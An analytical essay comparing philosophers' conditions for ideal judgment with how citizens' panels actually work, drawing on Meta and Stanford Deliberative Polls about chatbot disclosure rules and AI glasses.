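# Which Conditions of Ideal Judgment Citizens' Panels Can and Cannot Meet

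## Ideal judges and citizens' panels

A deliberative mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and then give a judgment. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and Deliberative Polls are all examples. In an older method with a similar purpose, philosophers test a moral or political principle by asking what people would accept if they were fully informed, competent, impartial, unhurried and free from bias. These imagined people are called idealized reasoners, and each improvement is called an idealizing condition. Some supporters of mini-publics treat a panel as the practical version of this thought experiment. Companies and public bodies have begun to convene panels on the rules that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should follow.

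One such rule requires a chatbot to say that it is a machine. A woman who has spent a week confiding in a chatbot she thought was a human counsellor will probably want the rule. A widower who enjoys talking to a companion program may find the reminder cruel, and a firm that uses chatbots for customer service may find it expensive. Whose judgment should count? An opinion poll would record what people think now, including people who have never considered how often chatbots are mistaken for humans. A committee of engineers would know more about chatbots, but that would not settle how much comfort to give up for candour.

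Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist, objected to two kinds of politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he used the word decisionism for politics that treats people's values as fixed facts for leaders to choose among or add up, and technocracy for politics in which experts pursue goals that nobody has debated. Neither allows argument to change what people want. Organizers of mini-publics try to allow this. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) write in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* that if the sample is representative and deliberates under good conditions, its considered judgments should represent what the larger population would think under similarly good conditions. They add that a great deal depends on these two assumptions. The counterfactual claim about what the larger population would think is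 a separate problem, and nobody can assess it until "good conditions" are defined.

### The conditions in their original statements

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the most demanding account in 1952. He proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain favourable way. Such an observer would be omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient (able to picture all those facts vividly, including how things feel to everyone affected), disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth excluded ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right would make the definition circular. Kawall (2006) points out in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that, on theories of this kind, the observer's approval makes the act right rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. An ideal observer judging the chatbot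 rule would know every conversation the rule would change, and would have no stake in the firm and no special fondness for the widower.

A year earlier, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls had deliberately required far less. His competent moral judges have four traits, each "to a certain requisite degree". They are normally intelligent. They know what an average intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know, as well as the particular facts of the case. They are reasonable, which for Rawls meant that they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, are willing to reconsider, and know their own prejudices well enough to try to correct for them. They also have a sympathetic knowledge of the conflicting interests, from experience where possible and otherwise from imagination, so that they can consider each interest as carefully as if it were their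 own. Rawls refused to define competence by the principles a judge accepts. If he had, the agreement of competent judges could never have counted in favour of a principle.

Competent people can still judge badly, so Rawls added seven tests for the judgment itself. The judge must have nothing to fear from the verdict, and nothing immediate and personal to gain from it. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel sure of the verdict. Competent judges at other times and places must have reached the same verdict on similar cases. The judgment must also be intuitive, by which Rawls means only that the judge does not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle.

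Panels do not easily meet the tests of stability and intuition. If a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third the other way, and the rest say they do not know, then on Rawls's rule none of them has made a considered judgment. A panel that splits 60 to 40 over the chatbot rule seems to be in much the same position. Rawls also wanted verdicts on cases. He would have collected verdicts on actual disputes, such as those about a helpline or a companion program, rather than put the chatbot rule to a vote. He would then have looked for a principle that yields the same verdicts when a competent person applies it deliberately to each case. A panel's ratings of principles in the abstract may be useful, but they are not considered judgments in Rawls's 1951 sense.

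In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned from judgments to desires. He called a desire rational if it survives cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly confronts it with relevant information, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt wanted this reflection to be value-free, so nobody tells the person what to want. He also distinguished objective rationality, which draws on all the relevant information available, from subjective rationality, which draws only on the beliefs that a person's present evidence supports. The widower would have to picture, repeatedly and in detail, relying on a confidant and then learning that it was software, and also hearing a disclaimer every evening. If he still wants no reminder after that, the wish is rational. A weekend event can supply the information but can hardly repeat it as often as Brandt's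 process requires.

Firth, Rawls and Brandt each describe what happens in a single mind, though Rawls goes on to compare several. Habermas instead describes a conversation. For Habermas (1998), the norms that can claim validity are those that everyone concerned could agree to as participants in a practical discourse, a shared argument about what to do. He adopted rules for such a discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. According to WordDisk, an online encyclopedia, these rules allow every competent speaker to take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No internal or external coercion may keep anyone from using these rights. Habermas calls a setting that meets these conditions the ideal speech situation. Böker, in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, adds that the discussion has no limit of time or space, a feature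 that matters for any real meeting.

Joshua Cohen brought the discussion closer to a political institution. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes his description of an association whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Cohen (1989) sets out an ideal deliberative procedure. Its participants are free, in that no prior authority binds them, and they must give reasons for whatever they propose. They are equal under the rules of the procedure, and also in a stronger sense, because their wealth and power outside the room do not affect their chance to contribute inside it. They aim at a consensus based on reasons, and vote if they cannot reach one.

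These accounts overlap enough to yield a working list of six conditions:

- **Information:** knowledge of the facts that bear on the choice, including what it would be like to live with each option.
- **Competence:** the ability to reason from those facts and to weigh arguments.
- **Impartiality:** giving other people's interests the weight one gives one's own.
- **Time:** enough of it to learn, object and think again.
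- **Freedom from bias:** the absence of distortions such as prejudice, selective attention or the pull of a group.
- **Equal hearing:** everyone can speak, and the others weigh what is said whoever says it.

Rawls treats impartiality and freedom from bias partly under one heading, but a person can have one without the other. A panel member whose brother sells companion software has an interest in the chatbot rule, and she may reason flawlessly in his favour. Another member has no stake in the rule but rejects it because the most confident man at her table did, so she is impartial but biased. The remedies also differ, since organizers can screen out conflicts of interest before the event, while the confident man's influence arises during it.

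The six conditions describe the circumstances in which people discuss and judge an issue. They leave out consensus, which matters to Habermas and Cohen, and Rawls's test of whether people feel sure of their judgments, because both describe the outcome.

### Why idealize at all

The everyday case for improving people's judgment before asking what they want is that ignorance can lead them to want things that would not benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her, and what she would want if she were better informed seems a safer guide to what would.

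In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that some philosophers who appeal to ideal conditions of judgment are not entitled to do so. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to check that my watch's battery is charged, because there is a right time and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. But if the reading on my watch made it the time, any reading would be correct, and I would no longer have this reason to look after the watch. Enoch's targets are theories on which people's responses make things good or right. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he observes that defenders of these theories rarely let all of our actual responses play that part. He thinks they face a dilemma. If they stay with actual desires, the theory gives absurd results about what is good for people. If they move to idealized desires, the natural reason for the move presupposes an independent truth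 of the kind they deny.

Sobel answers that the purpose of idealization is to give people an accurate understanding of the options, which requires no independent truth about value. His example is a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester has the person cleanse her palate between flavours, changes the order, and makes sure she is about equally hungry each time. None of this assumes that there is a correct favourite apart from her liking. The tester need not have any answer in mind, and can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers it.

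The answer works well for information. It is much less clear that it works for impartiality, because someone can fully understand what the chatbot rule would do to the widower and still not care. This is no fault in Sobel's argument, since he is defending an account of a person's own good, where impartiality hardly comes up. But a panel on public rules needs a further reason to require impartiality. Enoch himself grants that one kind of theory fares better, a revisionary theory, whose defender admits to changing the ordinary notion of value rather than describing it.

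A panel's organizer mainly has to decide what the panel's verdict is for. If there is a right answer about the chatbot rule and the panel is evidence of it, then the panel is like Enoch's watch, and briefings and facilitators help make it reliable, as a charged battery does for a watch. Someone who says instead that the rule is right because suitably placed citizens would accept it has to explain why those placements matter, and cannot say that they lead to better answers. Political philosophers offer another reason, based on public justification, which requires that rules be acceptable to all the suitably idealized people who live under them, for reasons of their own. A citizen's objection to a rule may rest on a factual mistake that she would readily disown, and setting that mistake aside respects her more than counting it does. This is a reason to idealize, but only as far as she could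 recognize the change as her own improvement.

### How far to idealize

Under radical idealization, people have all the relevant information and make no errors of inference. Firth's ideal observer is an example, and Brandt's objective rationality comes close. Under moderate idealization, people's reasoning improves only as far as one could reasonably expect them to improve it themselves.

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus chose moderate idealization. He argues that a person has a reason to accept a rule only if a respectable amount of good reasoning would lead her to it. People hold one another to account for breaking social rules, and it would be odd to blame someone for missing a consideration that she could have found only by superhuman inquiry. Kevin Vallier has defended the same choice, partly because radical idealization weakens the connection between a person and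 the reasons that others ascribe to her. A fully informed version of a devout believer, for example, may share few of her convictions, so justifying a rule to that version does not clearly justify it to her.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), idealizes citizens' values more than their knowledge. He thinks political rules must be justifiable to citizens who already accept some basic liberal ideas, such as that society should be a fair system of cooperation among free and equal members. A lottery also draws people who reject those ideas, and a briefing on chatbots will not change their minds. A panel could therefore be well informed, unhurried and fair without being a sample of the citizens Quong has in mind.

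The trouble with moderation is where to stop. "A respectable amount" of reasoning is vague, and a person who has done a respectable amount may be one fact away from changing her mind. Radical idealization avoids that arbitrariness, at the price of a standard that nobody can consult. (There are also doubts about whether full information is even a coherent idea.)

How far a panel falls short depends on how demanding a standard one picks. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, list what an informed judgment on a policy requires: the facts on all sides, the evidence that each alternative would work, the consequences for oneself and for others, what other people prefer and why, and what one gives up by choosing one policy over another. They say the relevant facts about a single piece of legislation can easily run into the thousands, so any forum can only aspire to supply them all. By a radical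 standard, then, every panel fails on information, and an organizer can't use the result to tell an excellent assembly from a careless one. By a moderate standard, a member of a panel on the chatbot rule needs to know roughly what present chatbots do, how often and in what settings people mistake them for humans, and how disclosure burdens those who must provide it or would rather not hear it. A good briefing might convey that much in an evening. A panel can meet this standard, so it is worth finding out whether it did.

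### What happens in a mini-public

Organizers of a Deliberative Poll typically draw a random sample, interview the people in it, and invite all of those interviewed, or a random subset, to the event. Other mini-publics stratify the sample by groups such as age and sex, or fill quotas. None of these methods produces a group that perfectly mirrors the population. O'Flynn and Sood, who looked at data from fourteen Deliberative Polls, report that roughly three-quarters of those invited do not come. Nearly 92 per cent of invitees took part in a local poll in China, but about 12 per cent did in one in Greece and 4.1 per cent in one in Argentina. Those who come are typically more knowledgeable than those who stay away. Prisoners, hospital patients and the homeless often have no chance of being invited.

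Participants in a Deliberative Poll answer a baseline questionnaire when they are recruited, then receive briefing materials that are supposed to make the best case for and against each option. According to O'Flynn and Sood, participants acquire about two-thirds of what they learn from such public sources before the small groups meet, although a fair number admit that they did not read everything. People who read a balanced document alone also tend to absorb the parts that suit them, but group discussion mostly corrects this.

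At the event, the organizers explain the rules of respectful debate and divide the participants into small groups, each with a facilitator who has usually had no more than a few hours of training. The groups discuss the issue and, in a Deliberative Poll, agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. The participants hear the answers in a plenary session and may then return to their groups. A Deliberative Poll takes a weekend, and other formats can run for several weeks. Each participant still has little time to speak. O'Flynn and Sood give the example of twenty people sharing five hours, which they say leaves ten minutes each. The correct figure is fifteen, assuming the facilitator doesn't speak.

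The formats end differently. Participants in a Deliberative Poll answer the same questions as before in a confidential questionnaire, and the organizers report how opinion has moved without asking participants to agree. A citizens' jury, which has a couple of dozen members rather than a Deliberative Poll's two or three hundred, works towards a shared statement or verdict, and a citizens' assembly normally ends in recommendations. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, considers this difference in outcome large. He values Deliberative Polls but regards them as interactive surveys in which citizens cannot take on the much harder task of building proposals together. A Deliberative Poll on the chatbot rule could show how support for a given wording changes, while an assembly could rewrite the rule so that the widower hears the disclosure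 once a month. But Rawls wanted judges who have nothing to fear from their verdicts, and a confidential questionnaire meets that condition better than a show of hands in front of neighbours.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the Deliberative Poll, judges the quality of such events by how far they meet five criteria. *Information* means that participants have access to reasonably accurate information that they think relevant. *Substantive balance* means that each side's arguments get answers from the other. *Diversity* means that the participants represent the main positions in the public. *Conscientiousness* means that they sincerely weigh the merits of the arguments, and *equal consideration* means that they do so regardless of who offers an argument. These criteria match the philosophers' conditions closely in some places and loosely in others.

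| Condition | Nearest of Fishkin's criteria | What should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Information | Briefing materials, expert sessions |
| Competence | Conscientiousness, in part | Small-group discussion |
| Impartiality | Conscientiousness and diversity, in part | Selection by lot, contact with other people's interests |
| Time | None | The schedule |
| Freedom from bias | Substantive balance | Balanced briefings, mixed groups, confidential answers |
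| Equal hearing | Equal consideration | Facilitators and ground rules |

Time has no criterion of its own, perhaps because an event's length depends more on budget than on theory. Competence is only partly covered, because conscientious people try to weigh the arguments but may not be able to. Diversity has no counterpart in Firth, whose single observer, unlike real people, does not need others. Kawall quotes the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who argues that people cannot trust their own thinking to discern its biases, while others may notice them easily. If she is right, a mixed group can reduce bias in a way that no amount of solitary study can.

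Fishkin is also a deliberative democrat using his own criteria to assess his own invention. O'Flynn and Sood avoided those criteria because they thought standards taken from deliberative theory would bias the assessment from the start. They instead used the political theorist Robert Dahl's five criteria for a democratic process, which include control of the agenda, a criterion missing from Fishkin's list. The omission matters because Alexy's rules allow anyone to introduce any assertion, whereas the members of a panel on the chatbot rule answer a question that somebody else has written.

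### Meeting a condition, approaching it, or never reaching it

The standards in this literature take three forms. Rawls sets a threshold by asking for traits "to a certain requisite degree". Fishkin states each criterion as the extent to which something is so. Firth asks for omniscience, which no actual person could have. A panel can therefore meet a condition, come closer to meeting it, or face a version that no one could meet, and showing each of these requires different evidence.

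To show that a panel met a threshold, someone must set the threshold in advance and then check that the participants reached it. For information about the chatbot rule, this could be a short test of the relevant facts with a pass mark. Showing an average gain in knowledge would not be enough, because a group can learn a lot and still fall below the threshold.

Showing that a panel came closer to the ideal requires comparing participants with themselves beforehand or, better, with a control group of similar people who answered the same questions but took no part. O'Flynn and Sood suggest surveying participants several times during the event. If their views change less and less between surveys, they may be nearing the opinions they would hold with full information. O'Flynn and Sood recognize that this inference is shaky, because opinions also settle after one-sided persuasion. Even if a panel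 does better on one condition, its verdict may be no closer to the ideal one, a difficulty economists call the problem of the second best.

Surveys can't help with a condition that nobody could meet, such as omniscience. The dispute there is about whether falling short matters, and Kawall thinks it matters less than critics suppose. We can predict how a bat will react without navigating by echo, as long as we have a good method of prediction. Similarly, people with decent characters and the relevant facts can often tell what an omniscient observer would approve of, and they approach the observer's standpoint as they learn more and become aware of their biases. This is persuasive for torture, Kawall's own example, but less so for the chatbot rule, where well-meaning people with the same facts disagree. Nobody can check a panel's judgment against the ideal observer's in the way we can check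 a prediction about a bat by watching the bat, so any confidence that the panel is a reliable predictor needs other grounds.

Böker argues that the ideal speech situation is useful because it cannot be reached, and that it was never meant as a blueprint. Since no actual discussion satisfies it, no authority may treat a justification as final, and citizens can always demand another. On this view, an organizer who announces that a panel has settled the chatbot rule has misunderstood the ideal, however good the panel was. Böker also makes the stronger claim that mini-publics cannot supply the critical attitude towards authority on which legitimacy depends, because that attitude grows out of a political culture and nobody can design it into an event. She allows that some panels have been highly critical, and one can doubt this claim while still accepting that no justification is final. If none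 is, a company that adopted the rule on a panel's advice would still have to justify it to the widower who did not take part.

Which of these relations holds therefore depends on the standard as well as the panel. The same weekend and briefing could make every member as well informed as Rawls required a competent judge to be, and still leave all of them immeasurably far from Firth's observer. Similarly, a few weeks may be ample for what Gaus would call a respectable amount of reasoning, but no number of weeks is enough for a discussion without limit.

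## Information in the Meta forums on chatbots and AI glasses

Information is the easiest of the six conditions to test, because organizers can ask the same factual questions before and after an event. Meta, which owns Facebook, has held several Deliberative Polls on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. One, in October 2023, was about the principles chatbots should follow, including how often they should tell users that they are machines. Another, in November 2025, was about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what is in front of the wearer. The lab tested participants' knowledge at both.

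### How the two forums worked

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 event. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of these and set aside another 1,502 as a control group. Of those interviewed, 1,545 people (9.4 per cent) deliberated, and 1,108 people in the control group completed both surveys.

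Participants worked through 38 proposals in one weekend. Each proposal came with background material and arguments for and against, which an advisory committee had vetted. Participants could watch video versions instead of reading. The rest followed the usual Deliberative Poll format, except that the small groups met online and software moderated them. The controls saw none of this. Each country had its own sample and deliberated in its own language, so the event was four separate Deliberative Polls.

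The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's June 2026 report on the US glasses forum covers 319 participants. The forum followed the same design. Participants considered, for example, whether the glasses should automatically select what to capture, and who should make the rules for using them in public, at work or school, and at home. They also answered some of the questions a second time, imagining a future in which most people wear such glasses. The lab added one new source of information, a chatbot that answered only questions about the briefing materials, and 56.5 per cent of participants used it.

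### What participants learned

Participants in the glasses forum answered five multiple-choice questions. The proportion who recognized an accurate description of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, rose from 51.2 to 78.7 per cent. It rose from 46.1 to 60.3 per cent for AI wearables, and from 38.4 to 55.0 per cent for "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Participants improved less on the two questions about how the technology works. Correct answers on how AI models learn rose from 40.0 to 47.2 per cent. Correct answers on what kind of data large language models use rose from 12.0 to 13.4 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference, because a change at least that large would occur almost half the time even if nobody had learned anything.

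On average, participants answered 1.9 of the five questions correctly before the event and 2.5 afterwards. After the event, nearly 40 per cent still failed to recognize an accurate description of AI wearables, the subject they had gathered to discuss.

In 2023 the lab asked five other questions. All the answers were in the briefing materials.

| Correct answers in 2023, before and after (%) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
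|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What hallucinations are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| What data language models use | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

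Participants in every country gained the most knowledge about hallucinations. In Brazil, about six fewer people in a sample of 336 correctly answered how chatbots work, which probably means that Brazilian participants learned nothing on this point rather than that the event confused them. Their average total score barely improved, from 1.5 correct answers to 1.7. Chang and colleagues also found that, on questions with a single right answer, knowledge rose where "don't know" answers fell. They infer that participants were mostly filling gaps, not necessarily giving up false beliefs.

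From the 2025 results the lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but "did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works". This slightly understates what participants learned, because the gain on how models learn, though small, was statistically significant. Still, the same pattern appeared in a similar forum on AI agents, held in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants understood some facts better afterwards but still found the technical side difficult. The German result on training data, up 13.6 points in 2023, shows that people can learn this kind of material in a weekend. Perhaps the explanation in the later briefing was poor, or the later question was harder.

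It is also uncertain how much of the learning came from the forums. Neither Chang and colleagues nor the lab compares the participants' gains in knowledge with those of the controls. Some participants may have remembered the questions and looked up the answers. Others tried the technology. In 2023, the share who had used ChatGPT or something like it rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys, depending on the country. Trying the technology is a good way for citizens to become informed, but it isn't the same as learning from a briefing.

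Citizens judging the chatbot rule mainly need to know what chatbots do to their users, not how language models work, just as people can judge a speed limit without understanding engines. But some technical facts are directly relevant to the choices. In 2023, at least 78 per cent of participants in every country favoured letting chatbots draw on past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their chat history. Deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it in training, and participants who do not know what data models learn from are unlikely to ask about this. Similarly, glasses that automatically select what to capture must first process the whole scene, including bystanders.

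The tests leave out most of what O'Flynn and Sood thought an informed judgment requires, such as the consequences of each option and what other people want. None of the five questions in 2023 covered how often people mistake chatbots for humans, or what happens to lonely users when a reminder interrupts them. A participant could have scored full marks without knowing anything about the widower's situation, while someone who failed the test might have listened closely to a person like him in her group.

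The scores cannot show how many participants met even a moderate standard of information, because the lab set no pass mark and published the results by question, not by person. Only 13.4 per cent of the 2025 participants answered the question on data correctly, so at most 13.4 per cent can have answered all five correctly. Whether three correct answers out of five would have been enough depends on which three, and on whether the other two questions mattered to the proposals.

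### Whether opinions changed

Better-informed people may reach the same conclusions as before, so Chang and colleagues measured opinion change separately, comparing participants with the control group. On most proposals, people gave a rating from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations without informing her. In Brazil, the participants' average rating fell by 1.06, from 5.08 to 4.02, while the controls' average rose by 0.09. The event's estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, a drop of 1.15 points.

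The control group is useful because people who answer a survey twice often change their answers for no obvious reason. In the United States, the control group did not attend the forum but still became significantly less willing to let an assistant chatbot say things that some people find offensive. Its average fell from 5.34 to 4.77.

With this method, Chang and colleagues found statistically significant effects on seven items in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. An effect counts as significant here if a difference that large would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when the event had done nothing. Each country had 36 items, so nearly two per country (36 × 0.05 = 1.8) should pass the test by chance alone.

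| Country | Significant differences, out of 36 | Expected by luck | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | 1.8 | about 0.2% |
| Germany | 8 | 1.8 | about 0.03% |
| Spain | 11 | 1.8 | below 0.01% |
| United States | 4 | 1.8 | about 10% |

The last column is calculated as if the 36 tests were independent, but they are related, because the same people answered every question and some of the proposals differ only by a clause. The expected number of lucky results is still 1.8, but related questions tend to pass or fail together, so four lucky results are probably more likely than the table suggests. Taken alone, the US result is therefore weak evidence that the forum changed anyone's opinions. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the results in Brazil, Germany and Spain.

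Results from the other countries make two of the four US effects look more credible. Relative to the controls, support for using past conversations without informing the user fell in all four countries, significantly in three. Support for using them when the user is informed and can delete the history rose in all four, again significantly in three. Chance would not be expected to affect the same proposals in separate samples, especially in the same direction.

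The German results have a different weakness, which is that participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items before the event. The differences were mostly small, but chance would have produced only about two of them. Five of the eight German effects are on these mismatched items, and in each case the gap between the groups shrank. Some of the apparent effect may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of groups that start out unusually high or low partly by chance to move back towards the average. On one of the five items, about people who secretly use a chatbot to help with their relationships, German participants hardly changed their view, while the controls became more opposed. This objection applies less to Brazil's large drop on past conversations, because there the gap between the groups grew.

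Another of the four US effects concerns the chatbot rule itself. Participants could choose a reminder with every response, periodic reminders, a single notice at registration, or no notice. Chang and colleagues treat the answers as a scale and report averages, which match their percentages if the four answers are scored one to four and "don't know" is scored five. That scoring would make the averages hard to interpret, because people who don't know are not expressing a stronger preference against reminders than people who want no notice. In the United States, support for a reminder with every response fell from 33.6 to 19 per cent, while support for a notice at registration rose from 30.4 to 39 per cent. After deliberation, a notice at registration was the most popular answer in all four countries, though it won a majority in none, and at most 5 per cent wanted no notice. If that answer became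 the rule, the widower and the woman who thought she had found a human counsellor would each be told only once.

In Meta's more generous account, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. This figure matches the German gain in knowledge about hallucinations. No country's overall answers to a proposal moved by much more than 16 points, so she seems to have counted learning what "hallucination" means as a change of perspective.

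Few opinions changed, but in a note at the front of the 2023 report, the Stanford lab points out that the unchanged ones are also considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. Rawls never required his competent judges to change their minds, and a person who has weighed the case against her view and rejected it has done everything one could ask of her. But a person who skipped the briefing and paid no attention would also give the same rating twice, so an unchanged rating is not evidence of careful thought. Finding that evidence would require knowing what the participants learned or, better, what reasons they gave. In 2024 the lab was still promising an analysis of their arguments.

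Opinions can also change a good deal while the average stays stable. In the 2025 forum, participants rated the idea that AI glasses should work out what to capture but ask permission first. The average rating barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.61. But the share who said they did not know, or gave no answer, fell from 14.9 to 4.4 per cent, and the numbers of supporters and opponents both grew, so some people had evidently formed opinions, and those opinions differed.

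Other ratings of the glasses did change. Opposition to glasses that always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7 to 80.4 per cent. These shifts are larger than most of those in the 2023 forum. But the lab compares participants with controls only on their answers before the event, so the effect of deliberation can't be separated from changes that would have happened anyway. The 2023 forum therefore remains better evidence on whether deliberation changed opinion.

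### Disagreements that remained

If people disagreed only because some of them knew more than others, giving everyone the same briefing should bring their views closer together. This seems to have happened in some cases. Spanish men were initially about 19 points more favourable than Spanish women to letting informed users do whatever they like with a chatbot, including romance. The gap fell to 12 points as women moved towards the men's position. In Brazil, young adults were initially much more accepting than everyone else of chatbots that use past conversations without informing the user, but their support fell by about 30 points, to the level of people over 55.

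Many other gaps hardly changed, and a few grew. In Germany, roughly 60 per cent of men but only about 35 per cent of women thought that chatbots should be able to say offensive things in certain circumstances, and deliberation barely changed this gap. American men remained about 20 points more favourable than American women to unrestricted use, including romance. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be human-like grew from 7 points to 14. The largest age gaps were in the United States, where before deliberation people under 45 were 20 to 40 points more supportive than older people of using chatbots for romance, for any legal purpose, or for help with human relationships. These gaps were only slightly smaller after a weekend of discussion.

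One possible explanation is that the groups want different things. This would suggest that participants were informed enough and still had a real conflict of values, which more facts would not resolve. Another is that they know different things of a kind that no briefing contains. A woman who has received abusive messages online knows something about offensive chatbots that a man who hasn't may have only read about. This would suggest that the participants were still not fully informed. The survey percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

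Some subgroups are also very small. People aged 18 to 24 made up 7 per cent of the German sample, or about 28 people. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with no more than primary education were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable chatbots than everyone else, but this group had only four of the 414 participants (0.98 per cent).

In the 2025 glasses forum, the lab found no statistically significant differences between men and women, or between age groups, before or after deliberation. This does not establish that the sexes and generations now agree about AI, because the sample was smaller than the American one in 2023, the lab compared average ratings, and rules about recording people are a different subject from whether a chatbot may flirt.

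Users and non-users of the technology also disagreed. In 2023, Americans who had used chatbots were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to unrestricted and romantic use. The gap narrowed slightly as both groups moved towards each other. In Brazil and Spain, however, users and non-users moved further apart on offensive chatbots. Non-users could hear from users in their groups, but what they heard evidently did not always reassure them.

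The countries also reached different conclusions about the same proposals. After deliberation, 65 per cent of Brazilians and 58.5 per cent of Spaniards supported letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalize responses, compared with 43.4 per cent of Americans and 32.1 per cent of Germans. When the proposal required the user's permission, all four countries approved. Support for human-like chatbots rose 16 points in Spain, to a majority, while in Germany opposition grew to 45.4 per cent and exceeded support. For the glasses, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in the United States wanted individuals to decide how to use them in public, while those in India slightly preferred government rules.

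The countries occasionally converged. Before the 2023 forum, 70 per cent of Brazilians but 47.1 per cent of Spaniards wanted chatbots to draw on the perspectives of international organizations even where these conflict with local ones. Afterwards the figures were 62.4 and 55.1 per cent. But on human-like chatbots, the gap between the most and least favourable countries grew from about 10 points to 14.

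These differences are a problem for the view that full information produces a single answer, but they don't refute it, because the relevant facts differ from place to place. Someone with reason to distrust her government may sensibly reject public rules that would suit her elsewhere, and American participants did say that they doubted their government's motives and competence. An organizer can still ask what informed Germans or informed Brazilians would accept. But the forums don't support a claim about what informed people in general would accept, at least on questions like how human a chatbot should seem.

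### Whether anyone could be fully informed

A better briefing or a longer event might repair the shortcomings described so far, but some philosophers have argued that full information is impossible even in principle. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) criticized an ambitious form of idealization, on which what is good for a person is whatever she would prefer if she were fully informed. He concluded that this approach is unworkable, though fifteen years later he defended idealization with the ice-cream test.

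To be fully informed about the lives open to her, a person has to know what each would be like well enough to compare them. Descriptions are a poor substitute for experience. In his later paper, Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple. If he had never tried one, reading about it would not tell him what he was missing. She therefore needs to have had the experiences, or something very like them. But some experiences rule out others. Sobel's 1994 example is the life of an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of living are open to her. A person who has tried the alternatives cannot also know firsthand what it is like to be unaware of them.

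The chatbot rule raises the same problem on a small scale. For a week, the woman in the example felt that another human being was listening to her, and she could feel this only because she did not know the counsellor was software. A panel member has to know this to understand the rule, but while she knows it, she cannot have the experience that the rule would prevent. Even the woman herself can now remember that week only as one in which she was misled.

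Sobel considered the proposal that a person could live each life in turn, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end, but he was not persuaded. The person who recovers the memories sees every life from a position that belongs to none of them. She might rate a quiet rural life poorly after remembering ten more exciting ones, although she was entirely content while living it, and it is unclear why the later judgment should count for more.

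In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati focuses on the person who is supposed to receive all this information. What a person can learn from an experience depends on her traits. A shy woman and an outgoing one may go to the same party and learn quite different things about parties. Someone able to appreciate every possible life would need traits that no single personality combines. We could imagine changing her traits as required, but then we would need a reason to think the resulting person's preferences have any authority over the original person. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle similarly argues that the standard for judging how well a person's life is going should not be wholly foreign to what she cares about. This is close to Vallier's worry about the devout believer.

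Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids part of this difficulty by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The informed self can allow for the actual self's tastes and limits, just as a wine expert can recommend a cheap bottle to a friend who would not notice the difference. This answers the complaint that the informed self's own preferences have become irrelevant, but it does not show that such an adviser could exist, since she would still have to know what all the lives are like.

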